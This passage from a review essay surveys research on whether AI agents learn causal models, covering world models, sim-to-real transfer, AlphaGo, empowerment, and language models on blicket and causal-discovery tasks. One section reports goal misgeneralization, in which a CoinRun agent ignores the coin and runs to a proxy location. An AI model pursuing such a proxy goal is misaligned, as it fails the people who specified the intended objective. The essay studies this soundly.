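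Another example shows how much regret violating the third condition can cause. The demonstrator always takes action 0, which earns 1/2. Action 1 earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, but it never appears in the records. A learner that has only the records cannot tell the environments apart, so it takes action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both. Its regret is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - p)$ in the first environment and $\frac{1}{2}p$ in the second. For any $p$, at least one of these is 1/4 or more, and a learner that copies the demonstrator has a regret of 1/2 in the first environment. After a single trial of action 1, the learner knows which environment it is in and can reduce its regret to zero.

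Yu's main target is a class of robot systems called world-action models, which first predict what will happen next and then infer the action that goes with it. It is tempting to think that such a system plans. In standard use, though, it draws a future $y$ in proportion to how often such futures followed the current history $h$ in the records, and then draws an action that usually accompanied that future. Averaged over the possible futures, this gives

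$$\sum_y p(y \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, y) = p(a \mid h),$$

which is just the demonstrator's own frequency of choosing $a$. If the operators lifted half the time, the system lifts half the time, whether or not lifting works. Predicting the future may still make training easier, as Yu acknowledges. To plan, the system would have to fix each candidate action in turn, predict its result and compare the results, and those predictions would be causal only under the three conditions.

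A model that meets the conditions on its records may still be wrong elsewhere. An agent that searches the model for reward tends to reach situations that the records barely cover, where it can exploit the model's errors as it would those of a hand-written simulator. Errors also build up over time, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's persistent challenges. If each predicted step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step prediction has a 37% chance of containing no error.

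### Finding the errors that matter

Most of these errors may be harmless. A world model can draw the wrong clouds and still be good for driving. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for the harmful ones. They define the transfer gap as the difference between the reward a policy received in a recorded real episode and the reward expected under the world model.

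To explain a gap, the method takes the recorded episode and replaces the real transition with the world model's at some steps. If the replacement changes the result, the episode leaves its recorded path, and the model generates the rest. Repeating this with different sets of steps shows how much of the gap each step accounts for. A long episode has too many possible sets to test them all, so the method first tests large blocks of steps, discards those that make no difference, and keeps dividing the rest.

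The first tests of the method used cases with a known right answer, with an ordinary game as the world model and an altered version as the "real world". In the video game Pong, the screen went black at 15 of about 1,860 steps, and a trained agent's score fell from a perfect 21 to 15. Only two of the blackouts caused the drop. One came at step 536 and did no visible damage until the agent lost a point at step 600. The method found both, but two standard tools for explaining predictions failed to do so on the full episode.

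A further test compared two learned world models with the original simulators, which stood in for reality. In Pong, the model DIAMOND overestimated the agent's score by 0.6 points after 100 steps and by 23.9 after 2,000. In a robot task with a cube, the model LeWM predicted success in 21 of 23 failed episodes. In one of them, the robot dropped the cube, but the model predicted that the robot picked it up again. Because all 23 episodes were failures, this test could not show whether LeWM also predicts failure in episodes that succeed.

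To check the diagnosis, Li and colleagues inserted real transitions into the model's version of an episode, starting with the steps their method identified as most responsible for the gap, until the model predicted the real outcome. In the 14 Pong episodes with a gap after 100 steps, this took 2.7 insertions on average, compared with 6.0 when they started with the steps where the predicted image was most wrong. In the cube task, where each insertion replaced a tenth of the episode, the advantage was smaller, at 5.2 insertions compared with 6.4 when they ranked steps by errors in the model's internal representation.

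These results fit the idea that a simulator has to match its target only in the respects that affect the outcome. They also show that visible accuracy is a poor measure of that match. But the method needs a recorded failure, so it can't certify a simulator in advance. It also assumes that the harmful errors are few and don't cancel out. And a repair corrects the prediction for only one episode, which doesn't show that an agent retrained on a better model would do well.

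### What real trials add, and how many it takes

Real trials can be used to estimate a simulator's parameters and to test whether it works like the target. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied the first use with a simulated pendulum that an agent has to control. A second simulator with a hidden mass and length stood in for the real pendulum. The engineer initially guessed 1 for both values, but the true mass was 2 and the true length 1.5. The researchers varied how many times they could try random forces on the "real" pendulum to estimate the two values, and how widely they randomised the values around the estimates in training.

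With no measurements, the trained agent scored about -771, where scores closer to zero are better. Five trials raised the score to about -420, ten to -344, and 50 to only -337. Randomising over the whole plausible range without measurements gave -749, although the range included the true values. Rizvi and Tomar attribute this to a policy trained for every plausible pendulum being mediocre on any particular one. Once they had measurements, randomising around the estimate made the results worse.

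The figure of ten trials depends on the amount of sensor noise. About five were enough with less noise, and closer to 50 were needed with more. The setting was also favourable, since the simulator had the right equations and only two unknown values. Rizvi and Tomar say that the problems with real robots come mostly from effects that the equations leave out, and they expect randomisation to be more useful there. They cite an earlier study in which adding random forces during training did well compared with more elaborate methods under such conditions.

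After 50 trials, the combined error in the pendulum's estimated mass and length had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64. The agent was by then doing almost as well as it ever would, even though its simulator was still quite wrong about the pendulum. Good performance in the world is therefore evidence that a policy works there, but weaker evidence that the simulator behind it is accurate.

Training in simulation can greatly reduce the amount of real-world data a robot needs. He and Xu describe a grasping system from 2019 that trained in simulation and then grasped 70% of real objects at the first attempt. After 5,000 real grasps it reached 91%, comparable to an earlier system that had needed 580,000.

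Testing the premise can take few trials when the error is large. In the floor example, the simulator predicts that 84% of pushes will succeed, but only 60% do. An engineer could try 20 pushes on randomly chosen warehouse floors and reject the prediction if 13 or fewer succeed. This test would catch the error three times in four and would wrongly reject a correct prediction only 3% of the time. It works even if nobody has thought of water or dust. To find out whether a different mix of floors fully explains the error, the engineer would also have to test pushes on dry and wet floors separately and compare the success rates with 90% and 30%.

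Ruling out rare failures takes many more real attempts. To be 95% confident that a robot drops fewer than one box in a thousand, an engineer needs about 3,000 attempts without a drop.

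## Whether the agent itself has causal understanding

The theorems that link competence to causal models don't show whether an agent understands what its actions cause or only has successful habits. One way to find out is to give it a problem its training didn't cover. Psychologists have long tested animals this way, because animals can't explain what they know.

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, describes how researchers rule out simpler explanations when an animal solves a problem. They choose a problem the animal hasn't met before, so it can't have learned the solution by trial and error. They check that the solution isn't part of the species' natural behaviour. They also vary the problem to see whether the animal responds to the properties that matter, such as whether a wire bends.

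Even with such controls, an agent can succeed without understanding why its actions work. In 2002 a crow called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Her success may have owed more to an inherited routine than to an understanding of what hooks do, as researchers at first thought possible. She sometimes bent a wire and then tried to use the unbent end, and later studies found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild. A trained program is easier to check in one respect, because engineers can keep a full record of what it encountered in training.

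### AlphaGo's search

Halina applies the psychologists' standards to AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In Halina's account, an animal that solves problems by insight must be able to try out actions mentally before performing them. It must also understand general properties of objects, such as weight and rigidity, that apply well beyond the situation in which it learned them.

AlphaGo has something like the capacity for mental trial. One neural network, the policy network, suggests moves. Its designers trained it on 28.4 million positions from human games and then had it play against earlier versions of itself. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each real move, the program runs many simulated games:

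1. It follows a promising line of play from the current position and adds a new move at the end.
2. It plays the rest of the game quickly and notes who wins.
3. It combines this result with the value network's estimate and updates its rating of every move along the line.

AlphaGo's search favours moves the policy network recommends, but it also tries moves it has rarely tried before. AlphaGo then plays the move the search tried most often. It can therefore reject a move because the simulated games went badly, without having lost a real game that way.

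AlphaGo's policy network won 85% of its games without search against Pachi, a Go program that plays at a strong amateur level, so good play alone is weak evidence that an agent looks ahead.

AlphaGo lacks general causal understanding. Its networks accept only a 19 × 19 board and learned from games under one set of rules. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners, and human players can adjust when told this, but AlphaGo can't. Its successor AlphaZero can learn chess and shogi as well as Go, but engineers have to retrain it for each game, and it carries nothing over from one game to the next.

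If a programmer put the Tibetan scoring rule into the search, the simulated games would end with the right winner, but the networks would still steer the search towards moves that win under the old rule. This is because AlphaGo's knowledge of what a move does to the board came from the programmed rules, while it learned by trial and error which positions tend to win.

Halina's requirement of generality is demanding. A mechanic who thoroughly understood only one engine would still have causal understanding of that engine. AlphaGo's failure at variants of Go seems to show that its understanding is narrow, but it was enough to overturn some accepted human ideas about the game, such as the proverb that "the second line is the route to defeat".

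### Empowerment

An agent that seeks only reward has little reason to acquire general knowledge. In *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain* (2024), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that an agent that instead tries to increase its control over its surroundings will learn their causal structure, and that learning this structure will increase its control.

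The measure of control is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It rests on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Empowerment is the greatest mutual information that an agent can achieve between its actions $A$ and their outcomes $O$:

$$\max_{p(a)} \; \sum_{a,\,o} p(a)\, p(o \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(o \mid a)}{p(o)},$$

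where $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes each action and $p(o)$ is how often each outcome then occurs. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, illustrate the idea with lighting controls. Suppose the dials below have eight brightness levels.

| Control | Effect of an action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Dimmer dial | Each of eight positions gives its own brightness | 3 bits |
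| Switch | Up turns the light on, down turns it off | 1 bit |
| Faulty switch | As above, but does the opposite one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Wheel-of-fortune dial | Each turn gives one of eight levels at random | 0 bits |

If someone sets the ordinary switch to up and down equally often, there is one bit of uncertainty about the light, and knowing the choice removes all of it. The faulty switch gives the wrong result 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty after the choice, so only 0.53 bits are under control. The definition takes a maximum over ways of choosing because a record of choices and results understates the control available to someone who rarely uses one of the options. For example, someone who leaves a working switch up nine times in ten gets only 0.47 bits from it. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has a reason to vary its actions. Unlike a crude curiosity-driven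 agent, it gains nothing from pure noise such as the wheel-of-fortune dial.

Gopnik finds signs of this motive in infants. In experiments in the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick. In studies of this kind, babies kept going even when they had almost stopped looking at the result, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked. In a more recent version, they alternated between kicking and lying still. Stopping is a way to find out whether the kicking moves the mobile, and a baby who only wanted the mobile to move would have had no reason to do it.

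Yiu and colleagues tested whether children and adults recognise empowering controls. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. One machine always produced the same size, one produced sizes that matched the slot used, and one produced sizes at random. The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked participants for an extra-small star. 81% of adults and 46% of children correctly chose the slot on the machine whose output matched its slots, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The participants had only watched a narrator use the machines, so the study shows that people can use an empowering control, but not that a drive for empowerment taught them how it worked.

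### Control without causal knowledge, and the reverse

Gopnik claims that an accurate causal model will "necessarily" increase empowerment. The earlier hidden coin example is a problem for this. In model B, the agent's choice changes the outcome on every trial. But both actions succeed half the time, so the agent's empowerment is zero, and learning that model B is true leaves it at zero. If the agent gets a sensor that shows the coin, its empowerment rises to one bit, although its actions have the same effects as before.

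Some causal knowledge concerns things nobody can change. Gopnik accepts that the moon causes the tides even though no one can move the moon, and says that in such cases the intervention only has to be conceivable. Knowing about the moon helps a sailor plan, but it doesn't give the sailor any more control over the tides.

An agent can also gain control without learning anything. Yiu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers usually treat empowerment as a property of states, and train agents to move to states with more options. A robot that rolls from the corner of a room to the middle can go in more directions, but it hasn't discovered anything.

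The robot with the button, the lamp and the door is a mixed case. If it can only press the button, it has no incentive to find out whether the light opens the door or the button does so directly, because it has one bit of control either way. It would have an incentive to find out if it could also cover the lamp. If the light opens the door, the robot could then have the lamp on with the door shut, a third outcome that would raise its empowerment to about 1.6 bits.

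The main result of *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) is that a network trained for empowerment represents only the features of its environment that matter for control. It is an open question whether these features are enough to recover the full causal structure among them. Yiu and colleagues say there is still no formal link between empowerment and causal models. For now, empowerment looks more promising as a motive for exploring than as a definition of causal knowledge.

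### Learning to experiment for reward

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, asked whether reward alone could produce an agent that experiments, without anyone programming a notion of cause into it. In their method, meta-reinforcement learning, the agent learns at two speeds. Training adjusts the weights of a recurrent network over millions of steps on many tasks. Within each task the network can learn only through its memory, so training favours weights that help it learn quickly.

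Each task was a new system of five numerical variables, one of them hidden. A variable's value was the sum of its causes' values, each multiplied by 1 or -1, plus a little noise. The agent had four steps to gather information. At each step, it could set a visible variable to 5 and see the values of the other visible variables. The environment then set one variable to -5, and the agent had to pick the variable it expected to have the highest value, which it received as its reward. After training, the researchers froze the agent's weights and tested it on 408 systems that they had kept out of training, along with every relabelled version of them.

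To do well, the agent has to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. If A raises B and lowers C, a very low observed B usually goes with a high C, but setting B to -5 doesn't change A, so C stays near zero.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained separate agents for three kinds of question, and in each case checked whether the advantage appeared where causal reasoning should matter:

- One agent saw only cases in which the chosen variable happened to be 5, without anyone having set it. It still earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations (p = 0.00006). The advantage appeared only when the variable in the final question had causes of its own, which is when setting and seeing give different answers.
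- An agent that could set variables did only slightly better overall than the agent that could not (p = 0.06). It did clearly better when the hidden variable was a confounder (p = 0.00001).
- A third agent had to say which variable would have been highest on the previous step if a different one had been set, with the same noise. It earned more than an agent facing fresh noise (p = 0.00002), but only when two or more variables tied for the highest average, so that the noise decided between them.

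The pattern of results is better evidence than the scores, because a general improvement in skill would not be confined to those cases.

Agents that chose which variables to set did significantly better than agents that chose at random, but exploration seems to have contributed less than this suggests. With four visible variables and four steps, setting each variable once reveals nearly everything. An agent choosing at random does this in only 9% of episodes and misses 1.3 variables on average. The trained agent could have gained its advantage just by not repeating itself, without using the result of one experiment to choose the next.

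Some of the knowledge was also built into the task. In all 59,049 possible systems, influences ran only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, so the agent never had to discover the direction of causation. It learned to quickly fill in the details of a familiar kind of system, a skill worth learning because the training systems varied.

The counterfactual result also depends on the simulator, because the agent could learn to answer hindsight questions only as the program reused the noise and rewarded correct answers. The agent learned the coupling that the programmers had chosen, in which noise adds the same amount regardless of the intervention.

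### Learning to experiment by imitation

Trial and error during training may not be necessary. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* whether an agent could learn to experiment by studying other people's experiments.

They used a similar environment with five variables, A to E. A programmed expert set each variable in turn, worked out the causal structure, and then took the action that would most increase a given goal variable. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions. In all the training systems, D had no influence on E, directly or indirectly. In the test systems, D was the main influence on E, and the agent had to discover this by experiment and use it.

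The agent earned close to the maximum reward, but some simple tricks also work fairly well on this task, such as repeating whichever action gave the goal variable its highest value, or relying on correlations. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four such tricks and found that they matched the expert's choices much more closely. The agent also needed its own experiments, since it performed much worse when the researchers removed the experimental phase or replaced it with passive observation of the same system.

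The agent needed varied training to handle new causal structures. The original training set contained 1,277 structures. When trained on 428, the agent still handled new ones to some extent, but when trained on 195 it generalised poorly and showed signs of having memorised its training data.

The agent learned only a little about how to experiment, since the expert always worked through the variables in order from a random starting point and the agent could copy that fixed routine. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent correctly experimented on combinations of five that it had never seen marked together. In both versions, the agent's use of the results was more impressive, because no training example had shown D affecting E, which is a good control by the standards of animal research.

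Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. The task described three objects, and a hidden rule rewarded choosing the one that was unique in colour, shape or texture. The model could change one feature of an object, choose that object, and see whether this earned a reward. It first read four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. It could then discover that the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers chose each set of examples as the best of ten on practice problems, so the result shows what the model could do with good guidance.

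They say these findings qualify Pearl's view that systems trained on data can't get beyond association. The results of an experiment are still experimental results when someone else reads about them, and the text that language models learn from contains many experiments. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, and they expect agents that also train by acting to be more robust.

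### When training never separates cause from companion

An agent can learn the wrong goal when its training levels vary too little. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

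Exploring the same levels more would hardly have helped. The agent couldn't move the coin, so reaching the coin and reaching the end always went together. Someone who can watch a barometer but not move its needle has the same problem telling whether the needle's fall causes the storm. Only a change to the levels could separate the two goals. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues needed more variety in a maze game, where they trained agents to find cheese in the top right-hand corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region where the cheese might appear was quite large.

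An agent can also run into a coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. This small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were much the same whether or not a coin was visible, and they were highest beside the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept running to the right and went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest.

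One part had therefore learned to use a direction as a proxy for the coin, and the other a place. It may be wrong to assume that such an agent has a single view of what causes its reward. Its knowledge of how to run and jump carried over to the new levels, so an agent can have usable knowledge of what its movements do but none of what its reward depends on.

### Language models and the blicket detector

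Much of the recent research gives language models a test that psychologists devised for children. The test uses a blicket detector, a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough to light it up, while a conjunctive rule requires all of them. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

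In 2022, Eliza Kosoy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning agents could master the arrangements they had trained on but not new ones, according to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026). In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that language models reliably identified disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones, a bias that adults share and young children largely don't.

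In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and six language models the same task with four objects. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that the word would be unfamiliar. Learners could test any combination as often as they liked. The table shows how many found both the right objects and the right rule.

| Learner | Conjunctive rule | Disjunctive rule |
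|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models do worse than the top human performers on conjunctive rules, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have been more accurate.

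Conjunctive rules are harder to learn because a success is less informative. If the machine lights up with objects 1 and 2 on it, the cause could be object 1, object 2, either of them or both together. The learner then has to test each object alone, expecting nothing to happen. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures whether language models do this. It makes a model alternate between stating its current guess and running a test, then compares the number of tests that conflict with the guess to the number that fit it. If a model wrongly believes that either object is enough and only tests them together, every result will fit its belief.

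For people, choosing the tests helped. Samiei and colleagues showed each adult in a second group the tests and results of one partner from the first group. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched, although both groups had the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but received the results of a partner's tests instead, and only 12% succeeded. Planning experiments apparently helps little, and may even confuse people, if the results don't answer the question they had in mind.

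The study doesn't show whether choosing tests helps language models, because the models chose their own tests in all 288 of their trials and none watched another's experiments. The task also didn't require much skill in exploration. There are only 15 ways to put one or more of four objects on the machine, and GPT-5 used about ten tests on average in its successful conjunctive trials. Each test can at best halve the number of remaining explanations, which starts at 32, so an ideal experimenter would need at least five. Prior knowledge could also have helped the models, since psychologists have published blicket studies for over two decades and the design is recognizable under a new name.

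Alderete and colleagues made the task less familiar by changing the rule partway through. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, alone and with two additions. One was a written procedure for exploring single objects, testing combinations, then reviewing and verifying hypotheses. The other was a set of monitors, in which a smaller model checked for signs such as a reliable rule that had stopped working. If it detected this, the program alerted the agent that the rule appeared to have changed and prompted it to investigate.

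Over 1,085 trials, the written procedure accounted for 94% of the improvement in accuracy, while the monitors kept the agent from committing too early to the old rule. Alderete and colleagues describe the monitors as expanding the range of hypotheses the agent can consider, but that expansion came from the designers, who had anticipated a changing rule and written a message about it. The additions gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time, even though the designers had written monitors for both possibilities.

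### Experiments on unfamiliar systems

Several teams have tried to remove prior knowledge altogether by generating causal systems at random and giving the variables meaningless names. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), models observe such a system, intervene on it a limited number of times and then submit a causal diagram. The F1 score combines the share of submitted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the model found.

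A standard statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. Random diagrams scored 23.6%, slightly more than GPT-5.4, because the true diagrams had so many arrows that guesses were often right. Deb and colleagues therefore regard the results more as a check on the benchmark than as an evaluation of the models, and newer models have since appeared. The errors are still informative, because the algorithm left out uncertain arrows while the language models included too many.

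*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores whether an agent solves its problem separately from whether it recovers the mechanism behind the answer. This directly tests whether a successful agent understands the mechanism or is acting from habit. Agents recovered the mechanism better when they combined passive observation with intervention than when they only intervened. A major weakness was that they stopped experimenting too soon, and making them check their conclusions against the evidence reduced this problem.

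In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Shen (2026) used records of agents' actions to trace their mistakes. Among the errors with an identifiable source, experimental design accounted for 94.4% when the causal relationships were linear and 84.5% when they were not, and later reasoning accounted for the rest. Agents were much better at drawing conclusions from well-chosen evidence than at collecting it. The earlier successes hardly tested the ability to collect evidence, since Dasgupta and colleagues gave their agent exactly as many steps as there were variables to set, and the agents of Lampinen and colleagues had an expert's routine to copy.
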